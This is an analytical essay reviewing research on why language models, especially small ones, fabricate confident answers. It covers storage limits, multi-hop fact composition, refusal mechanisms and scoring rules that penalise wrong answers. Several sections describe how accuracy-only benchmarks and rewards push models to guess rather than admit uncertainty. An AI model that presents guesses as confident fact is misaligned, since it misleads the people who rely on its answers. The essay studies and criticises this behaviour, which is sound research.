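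The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. A small model and a large one trained on the same text have the same minimum rate of fabrication if they are equally well calibrated, so the singleton argument can't explain why the small one fabricates more. It also doesn't cover arithmetic or facts that appear many times in training. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a separate cause of invented references to published articles, since most articles are mentioned more than once. The model in their proof writes freely instead of answering questions, so the bound doesn't explain why a model makes up an answer instead of refusing. Kalai and colleagues address that in their 2025 paper.

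### Knowledge, reasoning and size

If small models mainly lack room for facts, factual knowledge should improve with size more reliably than reasoning does. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 16 models, from 2 billion to more than 30 billion parameters. The knowledge score is an average over eight tests whose questions mostly require recalling or checking facts, such as medical exams and music trivia. The reasoning score is an average over 16 tests whose questions mostly require inference or calculation. Each score is rescaled so that the lowest result is 0 and the highest is 1.

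Within a family of models, knowledge scores rose with size more consistently than reasoning scores, and some models of 3 or 4 billion parameters already reasoned competitively. Asking for a chain of thought raised the reasoning score of 14 models but the knowledge score of only 9, and the overall change in knowledge was too small to distinguish from chance. Both results fit the missing-knowledge explanation, as does the finding in the study by Yang, Gao and Wu that quick answers improved more steeply with size.

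Wang and colleagues call the pattern descriptive, because larger models also differ in their training data and design. Their sorting of the tests is also rough, since MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, count as reasoning tests although both require a lot of specialist knowledge. The averages also hide large gains in mathematics. Between the Gemma 3 models of 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 43% to 61% on a medical exam and from 37% to 60% on an American mathematics competition. Wang and colleagues describe this family's gain in reasoning as modest, although the 23-point gain on the competition is hard to call modest.

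Another problem is that the knowledge tests used multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so a model could recognise an answer that it could not have produced. In a separate experiment on one science test and one mathematics test, the researchers replaced the right option with "none of the above", and accuracy fell by a median of 35 percentage points. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered it by only about 1 point. The knowledge scores may therefore overstate how many facts the models can recall unaided.

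### When the model has stored the fact

The main objection is that models also give wrong answers about facts they can recall. If a model names the right birthplace in one conversation and the wrong one in the next, the model can't simply lack that fact.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, then had it complete the sentence in one task and answer a question about it in another. The model attempted each task eight times, and they counted the fact as stored if more than half of its gradable answers to either task were right. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to pass the same threshold on four questions without the passage. Two asked for the answer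 in the usual direction, and two worked backwards from it, for example by asking which band played its first show at a given club.

The objection is largely right for the largest commercial models. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly. But Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters neither stored nor otherwise knew 85% of the facts, so failures to recall a stored fact can affect at most the other 15%. The version with 27 billion parameters lacked only 23%. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters also had a much wider gap between popular and obscure facts than the largest models did, as the storage argument predicts.

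The 85% may include some facts that the model learned only weakly. The researchers sampled answers at temperature 1, so a model that gave the right answer a 45% probability would usually miss the threshold. At temperature 0, it might get the same question right every time. Calderon and colleagues report that their findings hold at other thresholds.

Defenders of the missing-knowledge explanation can also reply that one correct answer does not show stable knowledge. If a model has a 20% chance of naming the right city each time, it will be right at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), even though it is wrong in four attempts out of five on average. Asking the same question in several wordings is a better test of whether the fact is firmly stored. But if every wrong answer counts as proof of weak knowledge, no result could count against the explanation. A separate test of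 storage avoids that problem, and it shows that some wrong answers are failures to recall a stored fact.

Those failures also make it harder to separate knowledge from reasoning. In models trained to reason at length, a chain of thought recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it had not stored. These were single facts that required no chain of inference, so the researchers think the extra text mainly helps the model find what it has stored. The prediction that more reasoning steps will remove few errors therefore holds much better for missing facts than for stored facts that are hard to recall.

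### Training on facts the model lacks

Later training can make stored facts harder to use. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that models fabricated more after fine-tuning, or further training, on facts that were new to them. One interpretation is that such training rewards a model for giving answers it has no basis for, and the model then does the same on other questions. If so, the result is as much evidence that the errors come from training models to answer as that they come from missing knowledge.

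Later work places more emphasis on damage to the model's existing knowledge. Citing the 2024 result, Calderon and colleagues suggest that new knowledge may interfere with the use of facts from pretraining, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) proposes a "forgetting law". Small models trained by distillation may be especially prone to both effects, because many of the larger model's answers will depend on facts that the small model never stored.

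## The case that training to answer causes the confidence

A model that lacks a fact or makes a faulty step can always reply "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues build their 2025 paper on this point, arguing that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable and that later training and scoring reward the model for guessing when it is unsure. If they are right, training explains why the model answers instead of saying it doesn't know, whatever caused the error.

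### Why pretraining leads to errors

According to the paper's main theorem, writing valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid, because a model can also judge statements using the probabilities it writes with.

Suppose the plausible statements on some matter consist of a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and the training text contains only valid ones. A judging test draws half its statements from the same source as the training text and half at random from E. The language model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Then

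error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and the total the training source assigns to them.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to misjudge a statement. If the model accepts a false statement, the test draws it with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often. If the model rejects valid statements, it must give all the statements it rejects, valid and false together, the same total probability as the training source does, to within δ. The valid ones can have at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in total, so the rest of that probability is on false ones.

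A birthday shows how tight the bound can be. A model with no information about somebody's birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model rejects them all. It misjudges the valid half of the test, which makes its error rate on the test 50%. Because it accepts no dates, δ is zero. The model must therefore write a wrong date at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate when writing a date is 364/365, also 99.7%.

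Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If it were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted statements by a single factor would improve the model's predictions, and training should make that change. A small δ is a weak kind of calibration because it concerns only one cut-off, and even the model that knows nothing about the birthday has it.

A model may judge badly because the facts are arbitrary, like birthdays. The paper extends the singleton bound to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know" replies, so adding such replies does not remove the minimum error rate. A model may also judge badly because it is poorly suited to the task. The paper's example is an old type of program that predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the program bases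 its next word only on "out of". It is therefore as likely to write "her mind" after one as after the other, and at least half of its completions are wrong if the two sentences are equally common.

Errors on arbitrary facts closely match the missing-knowledge explanation. Errors from poor models are closer to weak reasoning, since 47 × 86 follows a rule that a better model could learn. This half of the paper therefore supports both explanations of the error factor, and the argument about confidence does not depend on which is right.

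### Why a guess pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine, including MMLU-Pro, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but perhaps less than it gives a fair answer that contains fabrications.

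They propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a threshold t. A right answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the pt terms cancel to leave p > t.

At t = 0 the score is ordinary accuracy. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so answering raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that gets 59% of five-step questions right should answer them at t = 0.5 and refuse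 them at t = 0.75, unless it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

The choice of penalty greatly affects how two OpenAI models compare. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report that gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and refused to answer 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and refused to answer 1%. The table applies the rule to these figures.

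| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone but much lower with any of the penalties. A program that refused every question would score zero, which is better than either model's score with the penalties. If the two models had known the same facts, o4-mini's extra guessing would have produced 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones.

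Test scores can influence a model even though testing does not change its parameters. Kalai and colleagues point to developers' choices of training data, methods and finished models, since developers tend to keep whatever scores best. Reinforcement learning can have a more direct effect. If the reward is 1 for a matching answer and 0 for everything else, a refusal never scores higher than a wrong guess, and guesses are sometimes right. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues does not measure how much either effect contributes. In a talk, Santosh Vempala, one of its authors, described the work as "entirely theoretical".

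### What happens when the question states the penalty

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues added an experiment on four large models. Each model first answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions once, as it normally would. In a second condition, it wrote two independent answers to each question, compared them, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The article gives scores with and without a one-point penalty for wrong answers, so the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers.

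| Model | Right, ordinary | Right, with comparison | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The comparison removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who judged it by accuracy would drop it, which is the incentive the 2025 paper describes.

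The researchers then told the models that refusing would earn half credit, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for a wrong answer. All four models did better, even without the comparison. On a scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. So some of the models' readiness to guess was default behaviour that a sentence in the prompt could change.

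But the sentence was not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the comparison, so each would have done better by refusing every question. Defenders of the training explanation can reply that years of accuracy scoring had already shaped these models, and that one instruction cannot undo it. The experiment can't test that reply, because Kalai and colleagues did not train any model under the new rule. They also report that their technique helped when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case they used a different prompt, which had the model pick the better of the two answers instead of refusing. The experiment also included no small models.

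### Can a small model know its limits more easily?

On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues argue that it may be easier for a small model than a large one to identify questions it can't answer. For example, a model with no Māori can simply refuse a question in that language, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The researchers add that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

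The point about computation is true, but calibration alone doesn't enable a model to choose which answers to withhold. A model that is right on 30% of questions and gives 30% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. With a confidence threshold of t = 0.25, it would answer all of 100 questions and get 70 wrong. At t = 0.5, it would refuse them all, including the 30 it would have answered correctly.

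The Māori argument works where the question itself shows that it is beyond the model's ability. A few words are enough to identify the language, and perhaps some specialist subjects too. The argument could also work for obscure facts. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters lacked most of the facts, so refusing all such questions would have prevented most of its errors and lost few right answers.

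A model has more trouble judging its confidence on a multiplication problem that it half knows how to do. Every symbol in 47 × 86 is familiar, and the model gets many similar problems right. If Qwen3.5-0.8B assigned its average accuracy of 61% to every problem in the study by Bolton and colleagues, it would answer them all at t = 0.5 and refuse them all at t = 0.75. The length of the numbers would help it estimate difficulty somewhat, but two problems of the same length look much alike. Kalai and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a model that knows some Māori, and a small model doing multiplication is in much the same position.

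### A switch between answering and refusing

The training explanation is more plausible if a model has information about what it can answer and later training determines how it uses that information. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such information in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

While a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are small separate networks that rewrite each list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

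x ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ

Here x is the list of activations, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Many features each respond to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a tone.

They asked the Gemma models for details of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got every detail wrong, and dropped the rest. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers, and some separated them for all four kinds of name. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs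 released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues next changed the features to test whether they affect refusals. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time. Boosting the known-name feature lowered refusals slightly, and in one case the model invented details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without the boost. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that the network could no longer write the unknown-name feature's direction into its activations. Effects in the two larger models were similar but weaker.

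The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, before any instruction tuning. Pretraining seems to have produced a way to recognise familiar names, and later training seems to have connected it to refusing. Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma 2's developers included training examples that encourage refusals. A model trained without such examples might recognise that a name is unfamiliar and still make up an answer, as the training explanation predicts.

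However, the intervention was crude, because the added direction was about twice as large as the activations. The unknown-name feature also weakens the parts of the network (attention heads) that fetch details about a name, so boosting it may produce a refusal partly by making those details unavailable.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, has a similar mechanism in which refusing is the default. The conversation format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, and names activate "unknown name" features, which activate the first group further. When a name is familiar, "known answer" features suppress both groups and the model answers. When asked in a conversation which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it had no record of him. When given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation, it continued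 with "pickleball". Artificially boosting the "known answer" features in the conversation made it name an apparently random sport.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but does not know the fact requested. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Some of its "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model refuse to answer. The features explain only part of the behaviour, since the interventions had to be strong and boosting the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to name Michael Jordan's sport.

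An error like the Karpathy one can occur in multi-hop questions, where a model may recognise the film *Whispers*, and so pass the check, without knowing where its director was born. Sums, meanwhile, contain no unfamiliar names. The evidence for this switch is therefore strongest for questions about unknown people and things, and much weaker for the multi-step questions and sums on which small models often fail.

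### Refusal as a threshold

Recognising a name may be only one source of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) describe refusal more generally, as what a model does when its internal confidence falls below a threshold. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model.

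Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, and the researchers recorded its confidence in the option it chose. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining and a warning that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them had one. To predict the refusals, they fitted this formula:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty))

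The threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or refuse. In an invented example that leaves out difficulty, β₀ is 4 and β₁ is −10, so the threshold is 0.4. The model refuses 73% of the time at 30% confidence and 27% of the time at 50%.

Confidence from the first run predicted refusals in the second about ten times as strongly as alternatives such as the question's topic and wording. Confidence that the models stated in words also helped predict refusals, though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers told the models to decline below a given level of confidence, refusals changed as that level changed.

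Kumaran and colleagues also changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took the average activations from 25 high-confidence answers, subtracted the average from 25 low-confidence ones, and added the difference as the model answered new questions. This made the model refuse less often, and subtracting the difference made it refuse more often. The changes were at most 6% of the size of the activations, far smaller than those in Gemma 2. But they defined "high confidence" as a large gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining. The difference may therefore include the tendency to decline itself, which would make the result less surprising.

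Under the threshold account, a model might give a wrong answer without warning because its confidence in the answer is too high or because its threshold is too low. Failing to detect a mistake could cause the excess confidence. Training for accuracy encourages a low threshold, because the best threshold under ordinary grading is zero. Llama 3.1 70B refused only 4% of the time, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. We can't tell from that rate alone whether the model was too confident or its threshold was too low. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B refused most questions in the test by Bang and colleagues, so refusal probably also depends on the form of the question and the instructions.

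### Why would small models do worse?

Accuracy scoring rewards guessing in models of every size, so it can't by itself explain why small ones fabricate more. The equation for confident fabrication partly answers this objection. Suppose a large and a small model both give 90% of their wrong answers without warning, but the large one would be wrong on 20% of questions and the small one on 70%. The large model then fabricates on 18% of questions and the small one on 63%. Training can thus account for the missing doubt in both models, while the difference between them comes entirely from their error rates. The results of Jackson and colleagues fit this explanation, since only accuracy reliably improved with size.

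If small models also have a higher silence factor, defenders of the training explanation must explain why training affects them differently. One suggestion is that developers give small models less post-training, including less practice in refusing, but the available evidence does not establish this. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 both include small models, and both families were explicitly trained to refuse, according to the developers' reports that Ferrando and colleagues cite. In the test by Bang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused far more often than Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size. That gap suggests that something other than size matters a great deal, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the amount of post-training.

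Another suggested cause is distillation from confident larger models. None of the experiments described above compares small models that differ only in the model that taught them, so this too remains a conjecture. To see how it could happen, suppose a large model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and refuses the other 20. A small model learns to answer and refuse the same questions, but has room to store only 20 of the answers. Unless it guesses luckily, it will give 60 wrong answers, although its teacher gave none. If the teacher had guessed at the last 20 questions instead of refusing them, the small model would give 80 wrong answers. In this example, 60 of the 80 wrong answers come from copying a teacher that knows more, and the other 20 from the teacher's overconfidence.

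## Multi-step factual questions: are the facts missing, or the ability to combine them?

A model that gives the wrong birthplace for the director of *Whispers* may lack one of the two facts, or it may have both and fail to combine them. The obvious way to tell these failures apart is to ask about each fact separately and then ask the full question.

### Asking about each hop once

According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced this test in 2022. They asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects, and called the shortfall they found the "compositionality gap".

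The 2025 paper repeated the test on newer models. Each prompt contained ten solved examples that went straight from question to answer, so the models wrote no intermediate steps. The gap shrank with size in Llama 3, from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, though it did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion. In OLMo 2, another open model family, it shrank from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion.

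These percentages pool four tasks, only two of which are factual. The factual tasks are to name the capital of the country that contains a given park and to give the birth year of a book's author. The other two are to translate a word's antonym into Spanish and to add 100 to a number and double it. The gap also varies widely by task, ranging from 20% to 100% across 18 tasks in Llama 3 3B.

A more basic problem is that the test checks each hop only once, so a model can pass with facts it recalls only some of the time. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts in 70% of wordings and always correctly combines the facts it recalls. After answering both parts correctly when asked separately, it gets the full question, which words the facts differently, and recalls both only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The test would show a compositionality gap of 51%, even though the model has no trouble combining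 facts.

### Checking that the facts are stable

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this flaw. They built 390 questions from 79 dated historical events, such as the invention of the telephone in 1876. The questions ask a model to say which of two events came first, rank several events, pick one that happened after a given event, or pick one that fell between two others. Each question requires 2 to 11 facts. No lookup depends on the result of another, so a four-fact question requires a model to recall and compare several dates rather than follow a chain from one fact to the next.

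Yu and colleagues count a question only if the model passes two checks, which they call gates. First, the model must correctly answer four differently worded questions about each fact. Then it must correctly answer each sub-question on its own. If it still gets the full question wrong, they classify the error as a failure to combine the facts.

An invented example shows how much the extra questions help. Suppose a model recalls half its facts in 95% of wordings and the other half in only 50%, and again combines facts perfectly. With one question per fact, it would appear to fail 37% of two-fact questions. With five questions per fact, that falls to 13%, because few of the less reliable facts pass all five. But the remaining recall failures add up as questions require more facts. Even when every fact had passed all five checks, the same model would appear to fail 24% of four-fact questions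 and 43% of eight-fact questions, so a failure rate that rises with the number of facts isn't in itself evidence of weak reasoning.

In the real tests, checking with several wordings removed 15–44% of the questions that would have passed on the sub-questions alone, but it lowered each model's overall failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Unstable recall therefore explains some of the older compositionality gap, but apparently not most of it in these models.

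The failure rates in the table come from Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results. "Stable recall" measures how consistently the model answered the single-fact questions.

| Model | Main training after pretraining | Stable recall | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 87.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 78.9% | 100% |
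| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning from human preferences | 89.9% | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| DeepHermes-3-8B | Imitation of written reasoning | 88.0% | 47.4% | 61.9% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning from human preferences | 78.8% | 25.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | – |

The first three models recall the facts about equally well, yet they fail 0%, 12% and 47% of the two-fact questions that passed the checks. If missing facts caused most errors, models with similar recall should have similar failure rates. This is the study's main evidence that combining facts is a separate ability.

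However, few questions passed the checks, and the three rates come from 0 failures in 17 questions, 3 in 25 and 9 in 19. Chance could easily produce the difference between the first two. It would produce the difference between 0 in 17 and 9 in 19 only about once in a thousand tries, but that gap is smaller in the study's other tests. On a larger set of 360 short questions that passed the checks, Qwen3 again failed none, while DeepHermes failed 16% and Qwen2.5 failed 11%. On a set that mixed history with science, Qwen3 failed 21% and DeepHermes 24%. On a harder set of short questions, DeepHermes failed 40% and Qwen2.5 failed 50%. Qwen3 has the lowest failure rate in all four comparisons, but the order of the other two models varies.

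Some of the counted failures also came from questions with more than one correct answer. One sample question asks which event happened after the signing of Magna Carta in 1215, and the options include both the Black Death and the invention of the printing press, which both happened later. In one of the additional sets, a model had to name something that happened between the launch of Sputnik 1 and the moon landing. It correctly answered with Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, but the answer key accepted only the Cuban Missile Crisis.

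The marking adds further errors. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether each answer matched the key. In a check of 225 decisions, it accepted only 56% of the answers that a human considered correct. It accepted 72% of these answers from DeepHermes and 24% from Qwen2.5, so the marking may have lowered some models' scores more than others. Yu and colleagues deliberately included many doubtful cases in this check, so the marker probably did better overall, but they rightly call their failure rates upper limits. They also count refusals as failures. Of 251 failures they sorted by type, 27 were refusals and 70 came from formatting or scoring problems.

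### Do base models lack the facts?

Yu and colleagues conclude that base models, which have had no training after pretraining, fail because they don't know the facts. Stable recall was below 15% in all three base models they tested, and fewer than five questions passed the checks at any length.

That conclusion is doubtful. The Llama 3 base model with 8 billion parameters scored exactly 0%, while DeepHermes, built on a Llama 3 model of the same size, scored 88%. Models learn nearly all their facts in pretraining, so the base model probably knew many of these dates but could not follow the instructions about how to answer. A result for Mistral's base model supports this explanation. Its stable recall was 5%, but after brief reinforcement learning on a few hundred questions at most, it passed both checks on 34 questions in the four-fact group and answered all 34 correctly. So little training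 is unlikely to have taught it that much history. It probably taught the model to produce answers that the scoring could recognise.

### Training a model to combine facts

Off-the-shelf models differ in both their pretraining and their later training, so Yu and colleagues also trained four versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewarding correct answers to the multi-fact questions. The versions differed in the lengths of question used and the amount of training. The failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 69.8% to between 7.8% and 24.5%, while stable recall changed by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The model appears to have learned to combine facts it already had.

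But the model may have trained on the test questions. Depending on the version, the training set contained 120, 210 or 300 questions, exactly as many as the benchmark has at the lengths used for training. Yu and colleagues describe no separate test questions at those lengths. A model can improve on questions it has trained on by learning their answers.

One comparison is evidence against simple memorisation. Before training, the model failed 69.8% of the four-fact questions. When the researchers trained it to copy the correct answers to two-fact and four-fact questions, it still failed 63.8% of the four-fact ones. It should have done very well if the answers were easy to learn, though it may have had too little training to memorise them. A version trained to copy full written reasoning did worse than the original model, failing 76.9%.

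Question lengths that the model did not train on give a cleaner test, although the questions still draw on the same 79 events. Training on two-fact and four-fact questions lowered failure on six-fact questions from 78.9% to 59.5%, and on eight-fact questions from 81.1% to 74.2%. Only 38 six-fact questions passed the checks before training, so even the larger drop is close to what chance could produce. Failure on eight-fact questions fell to 36% only after the researchers added eight-fact questions to the training.

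After the same kind of training, Llama3-8B-Instruct failed 17.9% of the questions in the four-fact group. Yu and colleagues present this as a replication, but they give no failure rate for that model before training, so the result doesn't show how much it improved. The training experiments best support the claim that a model of this size can get better at some kinds of multi-fact question without learning new facts, but that most of what it learns does not carry over to longer questions.

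### Why the second lookup fails

A language model produces each token in a forward pass, which sends activations through a fixed stack of layers once, from first to last. If the model answers the *Whispers* question without writing any steps, it has to identify Douglas Jackson as the director and then find his birthplace within the same pass. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues, which found that a model can encode both facts but process the second one too late in the stack. By the time the model has identified the director, the activations may already have passed the layers that could have supplied his birthplace.

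*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* studies an eight-layer model trained from scratch on made-up facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation. The model learned every fact individually, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions, which require combining two facts. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop training, even when the first had appeared only on its own. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

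The difference arose in the upper layers. By the fifth layer, the model had identified the entity that links the two hops, so the first lookup had succeeded. The upper layers then had to look up the second fact from that entity. Training on single facts had not taught them to do this, because the answer to a single-fact question was already present by the fifth layer and the upper layers only had to turn it into output. A simple linear formula could reproduce this last stage almost perfectly for single facts, but not for two-hop questions.

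The researchers tested the explanation by training only the upper layers on the single facts, which they fed in directly as activations. The model then did substantially better on the two-hop questions it had been failing, although this training included no two-hop questions. They also built a version that ran its activations through the same layers twice, and it learned to answer all the types of two-hop question. Writing out an intermediate answer probably helps for a similar reason. Once the model has written "Douglas Jackson", the name goes back in as text, and the model can start looking up his birthplace from the first layer.

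Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same limit in ordinary English. They used biographies of 100,000 invented people, a design borrowed from Allen-Zhu and Li, and gave each person a friend and an enemy. A two-hop question might ask when somebody's friend was born. Whether they had 124 million, 354 million or 774 million parameters, the models got 93–94% of single-hop questions right but only about 1% of two-hop questions, even after training on examples of both.

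Karmim and colleagues then added text to the pretraining data that combined facts about some of the people. In the smallest model, the best mixture raised two-hop accuracy to 76% on people whose facts had appeared in combination, even though the later question-and-answer training left those people out. Accuracy on people whose facts had appeared only one at a time stayed at 1–2% with every mixture. This fits the eight-layer experiment, where the second group's friends and enemies all came from within that group, so none of their facts had served as the second hop.

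Text that named the linking person, used on its own, left accuracy at 2%. Text that left the name out raised it to 54% or 71%, depending on the format. One possible reason is that a statement such as "X's friend was born in May" lets the model store the combined answer as one more fact. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. Storing answers this way takes a lot of capacity. With six details per person and two relationships, each person has 12 combined facts in addition to the 6 single ones, and a small model already lacks room for the single ones.

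These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary models. Web text often mentions a book, its author and the author's birth year together. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether such text can replace deliberate examples of combined facts. In the 2025 test, Llama 3 1B answered 28% of the questions whose parts it knew, far more than 1%.

Ordinary models also don't always work through the hops in order. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* looked for the intermediate answer in the activations of Llama 3 3B. When the model correctly translated an antonym into Spanish, the English antonym usually appeared partway through the layers. But when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director was almost never detectable. Across tasks, the presence of an intermediate answer only weakly predicted accuracy. A late second lookup may explain many failures, but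 some correct answers don't seem to involve two lookups at all.

### Large models that know the facts

Much larger models also fail to use facts they have learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with TrapQA, which includes 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then a detail that rules one out. In the paper's example, the physicist did not formulate special relativity, so the answer must be Enrico Fermi rather than Albert Einstein, but a model may answer Einstein because of his familiar link to relativity.

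The researchers also asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little thinking allowed, answered both questions correctly in 76% of cases, but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors. Lacking both facts accounted for no more than 5.5% of any model's errors.

For DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, the error rate was 34% when it had answered both separate questions correctly and 41% when it had not. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so seeming to know the facts hardly helped. Either the model often fails to use facts it can state, or its correct answers to the separate questions are weak evidence that it knows them. As with the original compositionality gap, one correct answer about each scientist could be a lucky guess.

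Hu and colleagues suggest that common associations from pretraining outweigh the deciding detail. Their mathematical model gives this result partly because they assume that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates. They did not measure how often the associations occur in training data. A simple preference for famous people can't explain the errors, because all the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

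TrapQA is still useful evidence that a lack of storage doesn't explain every factual error. These models have far more than 10 billion parameters, yet some fail on facts that they give correctly elsewhere. Such errors are also hard to spot in smaller models. When Hu and colleagues ran the questions on Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53).

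### What supplying the facts repairs

Putting the facts in the prompt removed most errors in TrapQA, as expected if missing knowledge caused them. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and thinking level made no errors. The error rate of DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, the weakest of the eight, fell from 37.2% to 3.4%.

If a model improves when given the facts, that doesn't prove it lacked them. These models often already had the deciding facts in memory, and supplying a fact also saves a model from having to recall it at the right moment. The test therefore distinguishes missing knowledge from weak reasoning less clearly than it first appears to.

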